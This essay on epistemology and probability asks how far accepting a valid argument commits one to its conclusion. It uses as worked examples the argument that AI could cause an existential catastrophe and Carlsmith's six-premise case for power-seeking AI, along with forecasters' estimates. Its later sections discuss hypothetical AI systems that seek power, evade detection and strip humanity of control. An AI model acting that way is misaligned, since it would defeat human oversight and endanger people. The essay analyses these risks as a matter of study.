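# Accepting an Argument's Logic While Withholding Belief in Its Conclusion

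## What a valid argument requires of someone who accepts it

A person can follow an argument, find no fault in it, and still think its conclusion probably false. Philosophers discuss this situation in the theory of knowledge, in the study of probability, and in a long debate about what logic has to do with thinking. It has practical importance when the conclusion is alarming. One much-disputed example is the argument that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who know that argument well give its conclusion probabilities ranging from very low to high, and some of those who think it very unlikely can't name the step that fails.

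Whether these doubters are making a mistake depends on what accepting an argument commits a person to. Answering that requires a few terms from logic and probability.

### The terms

A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. *Logic and Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives this example: if it will rain tomorrow, I will get wet; it will rain tomorrow; so I will get wet. This argument is valid whatever the weather. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. "All whales are fish, all fish have gills, so all whales have gills" is valid but not sound, because whales are not fish.

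A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads. A prior is the credence a person has before considering a given argument or piece of evidence. A doctor who knows that one patient in a hundred has a certain disease starts with a prior of 0.01 that a patient has it. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. If nine in ten people with the disease test positive, the probability of a positive test, given the disease, is 0.9. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If nine in a hundred people without the disease also test positive, the ratio for a positive test is 0.9 divided by 0.09, or 10.

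Under Bayes' rule, the doctor multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 10, which gives odds of 10 to 99, or a credence of about 0.09. So a patient can test positive on a fairly good test and still probably be healthy. An observation that is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

### A four-premise argument about AI

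The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive very powerful AI. The science might prove too hard, humanity might ban the research, the systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably catch and disable the ones that do not. Denying all four gives a short argument for disaster:

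1. Researchers will learn how to build AI systems powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. If researchers learn how, somebody will build such systems, because no ban will hold.
3. If somebody builds them, some will have goals that lead them to destroy humanity unless people detect and disable them in time.
4. If some have such goals, people will fail to detect and disable them in time.

Therefore, AI systems will destroy humanity. ("Destroy" is loose. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as well as literal extinction, which comes close to existential catastrophe as defined above.)

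The argument is valid, and other writers divide the same material differently. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Loss of control*, uses five claims, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six. Writers also differ on whether the premises are conditional. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it, while Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates them as flat assertions. This difference matters when someone assigns probabilities to the premises. A credence in the flat claim "some AI systems will have destructive goals" already includes doubt about whether anyone will build such systems, so a reader who also counts that doubt under premise 2 counts it twice.

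### Why validity does not oblige anyone to believe the conclusion

Gilbert Harman argued that a reader who believes all four premises and sees that the conclusion follows is not thereby required to believe the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets out his account in detail. The view that she ought to believe it seems natural, but on his account it confuses deductive logic, which is about relations between propositions, with a theory of reasoning, which is about how people should form, keep and give up beliefs. A logician can establish that the four premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, but this doesn't settle which of the five the reader should give up. If the conclusion is badly at odds with her other evidence, the sensible course may be to drop premise 3.

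Harman also objected that the rule "believe whatever follows from your beliefs" would have people accumulate useless beliefs, such as "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly", which follows from "I am wearing blue socks". The rule would also require them to believe consequences whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. John Broome added that, because every proposition entails itself, the rule implies that a person ought to believe anything she already believes, however carelessly she formed the belief.

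Those who think logic does bear on belief have looked for a better rule. John MacFarlane calls such rules bridge principles, because they link facts about logical consequence to norms about belief, and he sorted the candidates into eighteen kinds. An important difference among them is the scope of "ought". In the narrow version, if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion. In the wide version, you ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion, so you can also comply by giving up a premise. Field (2009), in *What is the Normative Role of Logic?*, answers Harman's first complaint with the wide version, in which a valid argument rules out a combination of attitudes but does not determine which one to give up.

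### How doubt passes from premises to conclusion

Most people find the premises of an argument about the future likely or fairly likely, rather than simply believing or disbelieving them, so a rule for what these people should accept has to use credences. Adams and Levine pointed out that people who draw an inference normally want some assurance that the conclusion is probable, in addition to knowing that it follows from premises they accept.

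Ernest Adams, the first of that pair, worked with uncertainty, which is 1 minus the credence. His basic result, which Patrick Suppes had established in 1966, is that in a valid argument the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Field uses the same inequality as his bridge principle. If premises A1 to An obviously entail B, a person's credences should satisfy

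P(B) ≥ P(A1) + … + P(An) − (n − 1).

If a valid argument has six premises, each with a credence of 0.95, their uncertainties of 0.05 add up to 0.30, so the credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.70. If each premise has a credence of 0.80 instead, the uncertainties add up to 1.20. Since no uncertainty can be greater than 1, the rule then allows any credence in the conclusion.

Among a hundred equally likely futures, a premise with probability 0.95 is false in five. Six such premises are therefore all true in at least seventy futures, and because the argument is valid, the conclusion is true in those seventy too. A premise with probability 0.80 is false in twenty futures. If five such premises are each false in a different twenty, there is no future in which all five are true.

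| Credence in each premise | Least credence in the conclusion, four premises | Least credence in the conclusion, six premises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row deserves some attention. Somebody who thinks each of the four premises about AI three times as likely to be true as false would ordinarily say that she accepts them all. As far as this rule goes, she may give the conclusion any credence whatever. (The figures hold for the four-premise argument if each credence is the probability of a premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. With credences of that kind one can also multiply, to get the chance that all four premises hold, though multiplication has traps of its own.)

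The premise credences alone cannot guarantee a higher credence in the conclusion, provided that the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. But this guarantee is only a minimum. Someone can have low credence in the premises and high credence in the conclusion, since the conclusion may be true for some other reason. A reader who rejects premise 3 because she expects AI systems to have harmless goals may still expect a terrorist group to use one of those systems to destroy humanity.

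The sum also overstates the doubt when the conclusion would still follow without some of the premises. Adams and Levine proved a refined version in which the uncertainty of such premises counts for less. Suppose a defender of premise 3 offers two grounds for it, either of which would be enough: developers will reward AI systems for the wrong things, and systems will carry goals from training into situations where those goals do harm. If each ground has an uncertainty of 0.4, together they add at most 0.4 to the doubt about the conclusion, whereas the simple sum would add 0.8. A longer argument is therefore not always weaker, because the added premises may be alternative grounds rather than further claims that the conclusion depends on.

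### The author who believes every sentence in the book

In *The Paradox of the Preface*, the logician Makinson (1965) described an author who has written a long book and believes each statement in it. Readers have found errors in the author's earlier books, so the author writes in the preface that this one surely contains errors too. Each of these beliefs looks reasonable, but the author knows they cannot all be true.

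Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational on its own but the set is not. He admitted that this had a perhaps unwelcome consequence, since the author would have to change some beliefs to make the set rational. MacFarlane accepts that the author has two real obligations and cannot meet both. Most people who think in credences see little problem here. If the book contains 300 statements, the author gives each a credence of 0.99, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are true is about 5%. The author can therefore be confident of each statement while being nearly certain that at least one is false.

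So a person can believe each claim without believing that all of them are true. Whether this helps someone who doubts a conclusion about AI depends on how many premises the argument has and how probable they think each one is. If they give each of four premises a probability of 0.99, they must give the conclusion at least 0.96, and the preface paradox doesn't justify thinking it improbable. The paradox needs either a great many claims or claims that the person holds less firmly than the word "believe" suggests. In disputes about the future, the second is more likely.

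### Why an argument can change anyone's mind

A valid argument adds no facts to its premises. Standard Bayesian theory treats credences as probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. It also requires a rational person to be logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth and never less confident of a claim than of anything that entails it. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, give an easy example: somebody who is 80% confident that it is raining should be at least 80% confident that it is raining or snowing. The theory makes the same demand for every entailment, however hard it is to see. Oddly, a person who met this demand would have nothing to learn from an argument, because they would already have taken its logic into account.

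Real people have not ruled out every logical impossibility. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a student who has just learned to use truth tables and is checking a formula that is in fact a logical truth, using a table with four rows. It would be strange to call the student irrational for being unsure at the start, or for growing more confident as each row comes out true. Pettigrew builds on Ian Hacking's idea that what matters is the set of possibilities a person has not yet ruled out, some of which may be logically impossible. For example, someone who has never worked through the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers may leave open the possibility that there are only finitely many. Following a proof can rule out such possibilities, just as observation rules out others.

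The same thing can happen with the argument about AI. A reader might have a credence of 0.95 in each of the four premises, having thought about them on different occasions, and 0.10 in the conclusion because it sounds like the plot of a film. She has not noticed that these credences are inconsistent. When somebody puts the premises side by side, she sees that she must either raise her credence in the conclusion to at least 0.80 or become a good deal less sure of some premise. Which she should do depends on whether her evidence for the premises is better than her evidence against the conclusion.

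Skipper and Bjerring object that Hacking's version, which allows for limited reasoners, is too lenient because it includes no inference so obvious that a person must be able to draw it. Field limits his rule to obvious entailments, but concedes that there is no general answer to what counts as obvious. He observes that before Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous curve that fills a square, a rational person would have thought such a curve impossible, although that belief contradicted other things mathematicians accepted. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, thinks the debate has failed to distinguish three kinds of assessment. Separating them lets us say that the reader who had not yet connected the four premises fell short of a standard but was not to blame for it. Ignorance of the logic is hardly an excuse once somebody has set the argument out in four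 lines, but it may be a very good one when the argument runs to a hundred pages.

### Where doubt can enter

If someone accepts that the conclusion of the four-premise argument follows from its premises but gives that conclusion a credence of 0.05, then by Adams's inequality her uncertainties about the premises must add up to at least 0.95. She may be able to say which premises she doubts. Thorstad, for example, does not think anyone has shown that AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it.

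Or she may suspect that the argument only looks valid, because a word such as "powerful" might change meaning between one premise and the next. She may instead be so confident that the conclusion is false, on grounds unrelated to AI research, that she infers that at least one premise is false without knowing which. Or she may doubt her own judgment, because she has met persuasive arguments for false conclusions before and does not trust herself to tell them from sound ones. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named this position "epistemic learned helplessness".

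These questions are all separate from what to do about the risk. A homeowner who thinks a fire is very unlikely still buys insurance, and someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may want more done about it than someone who puts it at 50% but thinks nothing would help.

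## Multiplying probabilities across many stages

Someone can give the conclusion of the four-premise argument a credence of 0.05 while having only moderate doubts about each premise. If she gives each premise a probability of 0.47, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47, or about 0.05.

People accept the arithmetic but dispute whether the probabilities that go into it are accurate, and in particular whether splitting an event into stages leads forecasters to underestimate how likely it is.

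### The chain rule and its shortcut

For three events, the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. If A happens in 600 of them, B happens in half of those 600, and C happens in two thirds of the remaining 300, then all three happen in 200 futures. That is 20%, or 0.6 × 0.5 × 2/3. The same method works for any number of events, in any order, whether or not they influence one another.

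The shortcut P(A) × P(B) × P(C) requires the events to be independent. Suppose three lamps share a fuse and each is out 1% of the time. The shortcut puts the chance that all three are out at one in a million. But if a blown fuse is nearly always the cause, the real chance is close to 1%.

### Six stages of doom

In his August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Nate Silver, the statistician who edited the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists the stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

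By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets, where the prices of bets serve as probabilities, put his chance at about 75%.

Events with a probability of 2% do sometimes happen, and Arbital allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. The 25% implied by Silver's numbers is harder to defend. It was in effect a forecast about a candidate who had already survived the scrutiny and the early states, and by then bettors gave such a candidate three times that chance of winning.

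Silver explained in May 2016 that he had no proper model. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver said FiveThirtyEight had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, which gave a false impression of precision. A formal model would have had little to work with, since the present nomination system dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy. In early January, Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance.

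He also suggested that 10 to 12% would have been a better starting figure, based on six or eight earlier candidates who seemed comparable, none of whom won. If a forecaster starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then no successes in six tries gives the next candidate a one in eight chance, and none in eight tries gives one in ten. The election forecaster Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model but was unimpressed by the new number, which he thought was high enough to be less embarrassing while still low enough to be credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

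### Three ways to get the numbers wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, blamed the use of six stages. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he described the fallacy as listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a result that is too low. He identified three faults behind it.

One error is failing to condition on the earlier stages. A forecaster who asks "could Trump collect enough delegates?" in August 2015 will probably picture the Trump of August 2015. The chain rule requires the probability for a Trump who has already won in the early states. In a small model with invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that Trump is a weak candidate, who passes each stage with probability 0.4, and a 20% chance that he has a hold on Republican voters that pundits have missed, in which case he passes each stage with probability 0.9. Taken alone, each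 stage has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, which is Silver's figure. But every stage he passes is evidence that he is the strong candidate.

| Stage | Chance of passing, taken alone | Chance of passing, given that he passed the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| All six | 0.016 | 0.11 |

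In this model, the correct probability of passing all six stages is 11%, seven times what multiplying the six halves gives. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market estimates. Other made-up numbers would give different results, but the right-hand column rises whenever one unknown fact affects several stages in the same direction.

Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know about this fault and try to condition on earlier stages adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a forecaster's mind much less than watching him do it.

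Another fault is to ignore other routes to the outcome. The chain rule gives the probability that every listed stage happens, which equals the probability of the outcome only if the outcome needs all of them. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that there was no convention fight to win in the sixth. Arbital lists this as an example, although Yudkowsky did not think that other routes played a critical part in Silver's error. The omission matters less when the stages closely match the ways the outcome could happen. Joe Carlsmith divided the argument that AI systems will seize power into six premises, and most of the stories people tell about this pass through nearly all of them. One exception is a loss of control through large numbers of AI systems that each behave well but interact badly.

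The last fault is reluctance to use extreme numbers. Suppose an event really has a 90% chance, and a sceptic divides it into 24 stages. A reader who gives each stage 0.95 probably feels she has been generous, but 0.95 to the 24th power is 0.29. To get back to 90% she would have to give each stage about 0.996. Few people are comfortable with a number like that for anything in politics or technology, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Yudkowsky points out that the market price in March 2016 implied about a 90% chance that Trump would get the delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages.

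### Hidden correlation

Of these faults, failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones may well cause the largest errors in arguments about AI, because a person's answers at different stages tend to come from the same few habits of thought. Someone who expects technologies to change abruptly will tend to think both that AI systems will be hard to control and that an uncontrolled system could take over quickly. Someone who thinks commercial incentives usually outweigh caution will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them. A sceptic estimating the last stage has to assume that the earlier ones turned out contrary to his expectations. He can accept each of those outcomes and still keep the habit of thought that misled him, though that habit is what he most needs to revise.

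Disagreement makes the problem worse. People usually put numbers on an argument like Carlsmith's because someone else finds it convincing. If the first three stages turn out as that person expected, this is evidence for their whole view, including the parts that bear on stage four. The sceptic may not know what that view is, which makes it hard to forecast as if it were right.

A little evidence suggests that answers do move together. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for the six stages. For 13 of the 15 pairs of stages, the correlation across reviewers was positive, meaning that reviewers who gave a high number at one stage tended to give a high number at the other. If each correlation were as likely to be negative as positive, and all 15 were independent, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

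That figure deserves almost no weight. The 15 correlations come from only six sets of answers, so they are far from independent. The calculation left out one anonymous reviewer. Another reviewer, Nate Soares, used his own breakdown, which the calculation converted to Carlsmith's by spreading a single 0.95 evenly over two stages and another 0.95 evenly over three. This gave him uniformly high numbers, which helped make the correlations positive in such a small sample. Even a clean result would show only that some reviewers were more worried than others at every stage, which could happen even if they all conditioned perfectly well.

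### In defence of splitting things up

Apart from Silver, Yudkowsky's main example of the fallacy was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied together the probabilities of avoiding each one. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman (2016) responded within days in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, pointing out that his probabilities were already conditional. For instance, he had counted the collapse of society separately, so his estimate of the chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society stayed intact. He had also looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none likely enough to matter. He put physical revival, as opposed to scanning and simulating the brain, below 0.1%. He denied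 having had a motive to reach a low number, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work, had set the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model, and would have signed up if the number had come out higher.

He conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen A, B and C happen and then judge how likely D is, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He had also made a version of the third mistake. His first model had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for unlisted reasons, and he cut them in a later version.

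A reader of Yudkowsky's post showed how hard conditioning is even for someone who tries. By Kaufman's figures, the chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen was about 3%. If that happened, one possible reason is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Researchers would then be much more likely to develop the technology for revival, so almost every later number in the model would have to change. Kaufman's list had about 30 numbers, and nobody can work through every such explanation for all of them.

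Kaufman bases his case for the method on sales, where companies routinely estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying. He says this works much better than guessing the total. He is probably right about that, but a company can count how many of last month's visitors reached each step. Nobody has such counts for the steps to cryonic revival or to an AI catastrophe, and this lack of data lets the biases distort the estimates.

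Good forecasters also seem to split questions up. In the Good Judgment Project, a large research tournament, volunteers forecast world events and the organisers scored their forecasts. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post quoted one participant's recollection that the top forecasters there used this method "all the time". This is a single second-hand recollection, and it doesn't show whether those forecasters did better on the questions they split up.

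Better evidence comes from experiments in which people judge, as a whole, how likely several things are to all happen. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel reported an experiment in which most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins about 48% of the time and the second 50%. People apparently start from the 90% and don't reduce it enough, an error they would have avoided by multiplying the probabilities.

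Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a more blatant error in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. More than 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The error rate varies with the material. Costello and Watts's *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016) reports that in one study it was up to 85% when one event was improbable and the other probable, and as low as 10% when both were improbable.

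### The same noise, in both directions

Costello and Watts explain these errors with a model that also shows when splitting an event up helps and when it hurts. They suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling a sample of cases and counting how many fit, and that they misread each case with some small probability d. The average estimate of an event whose true probability is P is then

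(1 − 2d) × P + d.

This pulls every estimate towards the middle. If d is 0.05, people will on average put an event with a true probability of 0.99 at about 0.94 and one with a true probability of 0.01 at about 0.06. (In its original form the model could not produce error rates above 50%, so Costello and Watts had to extend it to cover the Linda result.)

In the 24-stage example, the event is 90% likely and each stage has a true probability of 0.996. Someone with a d of 0.05 who judges the event as a whole will say about 86%, which is fairly accurate. If she judges the 24 stages separately, she will put each at about 0.946, and the product is 26%. The whole-event judgment is worse for an event that has a 2% chance and consists of six stages at about 0.52 each. She will say 7% if she judges it as a whole, which is more than three times too high. If she judges each stage separately, her estimates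 will be almost exactly right because the noise has little effect on numbers near one half, and their product will be close to 2%.

If the model is roughly right, splitting an event into stages should improve an estimate when the stages are few and each is truly uncertain, but ruin it when they are many and each is nearly sure to happen. Either kind of split can produce a final probability of 2%, so readers can't tell from a small final number whether the method worked.

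The same noise makes people overestimate a risk when somebody lists the many ways it could happen. Suppose a disaster could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 1%, for a total of 10%. The person in the model says 14% when asked about the disaster as a whole. When asked about each way separately, she says about 6% for each, and her answers add up to 59%.

Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this effect in 1994, which they called support theory. On their account people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and a description that spells out the possibilities brings more of them to mind. In one of their studies, people put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%. (The true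 figure was over 90%, so on that occasion the longer description brought people nearer to the truth.)

People who expect disaster from AI can commit a version of the multiple-stage fallacy as easily as sceptics can. Suppose someone argues that two dozen things will change between the time when people can still correct an AI system and the time when they can't, and that a mistake about any of them would be fatal. A listener who gives each fatal mistake a 5% chance, thinking that modest, has to accept a 71% chance of at least one. If the chance of each is actually closer to 0.4%, the chance of at least one is about 10%. These are the numbers from the 24-stage example with success and failure swapped. Correlation matters here too, because developers who have prevented the first twenty mistakes are probably good at it, and their chance of preventing the next is higher than it looked at the start.

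### Transformative AI by 2043

The most ambitious use of the method on AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour. They listed ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

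| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
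| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the usual errors and used conditional probabilities. They thought that getting above 10% would take unreasonably high numbers. But ten steps that average about 79% multiply to about 10%, and 79% doesn't seem like an extreme probability for any single claim. Their view that it was unreasonable for ten steps in a row may reflect Yudkowsky's third fault or a correct judgment that the steps are hard, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which.

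On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic argued that the argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* had the wrong structure, whatever its numbers. He compared it to saying that the sum of five bell-curve quantities has a 1 in 32 chance of being above average because each of the five must be above average. The true chance is one half, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. Similarly, much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and very capable AI could make do with poor robots. War and slow training would cause delays, which should be added together and compared with the time available.

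Suppose AGI would arrive in 2034 if nothing went wrong, and there are five possible setbacks, each with a 30% chance of happening and each costing four years. The chance that none of them happens is 17%. But AGI would still arrive by 2043 with two setbacks, and the chance of two or fewer is 84%.

Sanders replied that his figure for war already meant the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, and that he expected most wars not to cause such a delay. On the bell curves, he said he had multiplied conditional probabilities, which accounts for dependence between the steps. The critic answered that conditioning did not help, because he still couldn't tell what event each number referred to. The third step, read literally, already implies the conclusion, because if AI does human-equivalent work for under $25 an hour, transformative AGI has arrived. The critic seems to be right. The chain rule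 works for any clearly defined events, but "we avoid derailment" is closer to an adjustment that lengthens the forecast.

Three years later, some of the steps look different. The lowest probability was for running costs, and it was based largely on estimates of how much computing it takes to match a brain. AI models now write working software for much less than a programmer would charge, so for some kinds of work the price is already below $25 an hour. For the step on algorithms, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that the software tasks these models can complete are quickly getting longer.

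But software is far from "nearly all valuable work". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* identifies messy, real-world tasks as the main remaining gap, and describes attempts to measure it by having AI managers run a real café and a shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Robots are also behind. Carmakers have tried humanoid robots in their plants, but the fourth step requires cheap, good robots in large numbers. Nobody can score the derailments until much nearer 2043.

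If a reader treats the first three steps as certain, which is too generous, the other seven still multiply to 10%, and the five derailment steps alone to 38%. But Sanders explained that the derailment figures were as low as they were because he expected AGI, if it came at all, to come near the end of the period, with no years to spare. If the algorithms arrive early, a war would matter only if it delayed AGI by a decade or more, so the probability of avoiding derailment by war should rise. The date of arrival links nearly all the steps, much as Trump's hidden strength did, so a reader who updates one number has to update the rest.

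The 0.4% figure is also low partly because the bar is high. Sanders said that he would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, that he was "very bullish on AI progress", and that he thought AI safety was an important problem. An AI system could be dangerous long before it could do a plumber's job for $25 an hour, so someone who accepted the 0.4% would have learned little about the chance of a catastrophe.

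### Checking a decomposition

A few tests catch most of these mistakes. The easiest is to change the number of stages. If merging ten stages into four, and estimating those four afresh, moves the answer from 0.4% to 8%, then the answer depended on how the event was divided. Another test is to estimate the probability of the whole event directly before multiplying anything. When the two figures differ greatly, the experiments above suggest trusting the product if the stages are few and truly uncertain, and the direct estimate if they are many and each is nearly certain.

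The best exercise for conditioning is to write down, before estimating a late stage, the most likely story of how the earlier ones came true. The reader who put 0.47 on each of the four premises about AI might do this for the last premise, that people will fail to detect and disable dangerous systems in time. She has to suppose that researchers learned to build systems powerful enough to destroy humanity, that no ban held, and that some of the systems have goals that would lead them to do it. People in that world have probably been careless for some time, so if 0.47 was her figure for the present world, it is too low for that one. She might also picture a world in which good monitoring persuaded governments to allow the research, and then the figure should come down.

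She can also ask what she would believe if all but the last two stages had already happened. Silver gave each of his six stages a 50% chance, which committed him to 25% at that point, and he could have checked in August 2015 whether he believed it. She can then ask whether the outcome could happen without one of the stages, in which case the other routes need a probability of their own. If the stages are amounts, such as costs or years of delay, rather than events that may or may not happen, she should add them up and see whether the total fits.

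## A worked case: the six-premise argument about power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method on the argument that AI systems will take control from people. He was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and he knew about the traps. His six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

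1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion), that make plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power would do for them. 65%
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. 80%
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they meet in use, are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. 40%
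4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them. 65%
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. 40%
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. 95%

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He regarded it as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

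Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to rid a system of every tendency to seek power, but thought training might remove enough of it. He also noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of all humanity losing control.

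### How firm the 5% was

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Six premises at 32% each give about 0.1%, and six at 86% each give about 40%, so the inputs don't have to be extreme to produce that range. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day.

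Carlsmith partly answered the worry about multiple stages by adding an appendix with other versions of the argument. A shorter one has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to a little under 5%. Others use positively worded premises, such as "it won't be possible to build such systems", for readers who feel that a low number is always the cautious choice. These versions give about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. But Carlsmith had chosen all these numbers to be consistent with one another, and he didn't think the exercise did much to remove bias.

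He had two further reasons to favor a lower probability. The whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such stories usually turn out wrong. He also talked about AI mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom were in that circle because they already worried about it. He tried to allow for both reasons in the six probabilities, so a reader can't derive his 40% for premise 3 from the arguments about premise 3 alone.

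Carlsmith defended printing numbers anyway because he thought "significant risk" was even less informative and numbers let people find out where they disagree. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues instead that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and that policymakers can ask experts for things other than a probability.

### What the reviewers made of it

Twelve reviewers gave their own figures, with totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table includes three of them: Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk; the forecaster Eli Lifland; and David Thorstad. The last column gives the median answers, as of May 2023, of a group of superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records of forecasting short-range questions.

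| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Lifland | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 90% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 80% | 0.5% | 5% |
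| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 30% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Total they stated | 5% | above 77% | 30% | 0.00002% | 1% |

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares first assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of the three-premise version. These multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was too low. He then made quick estimates for the six-premise version and got 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he too gives lower totals when an argument has more stages.

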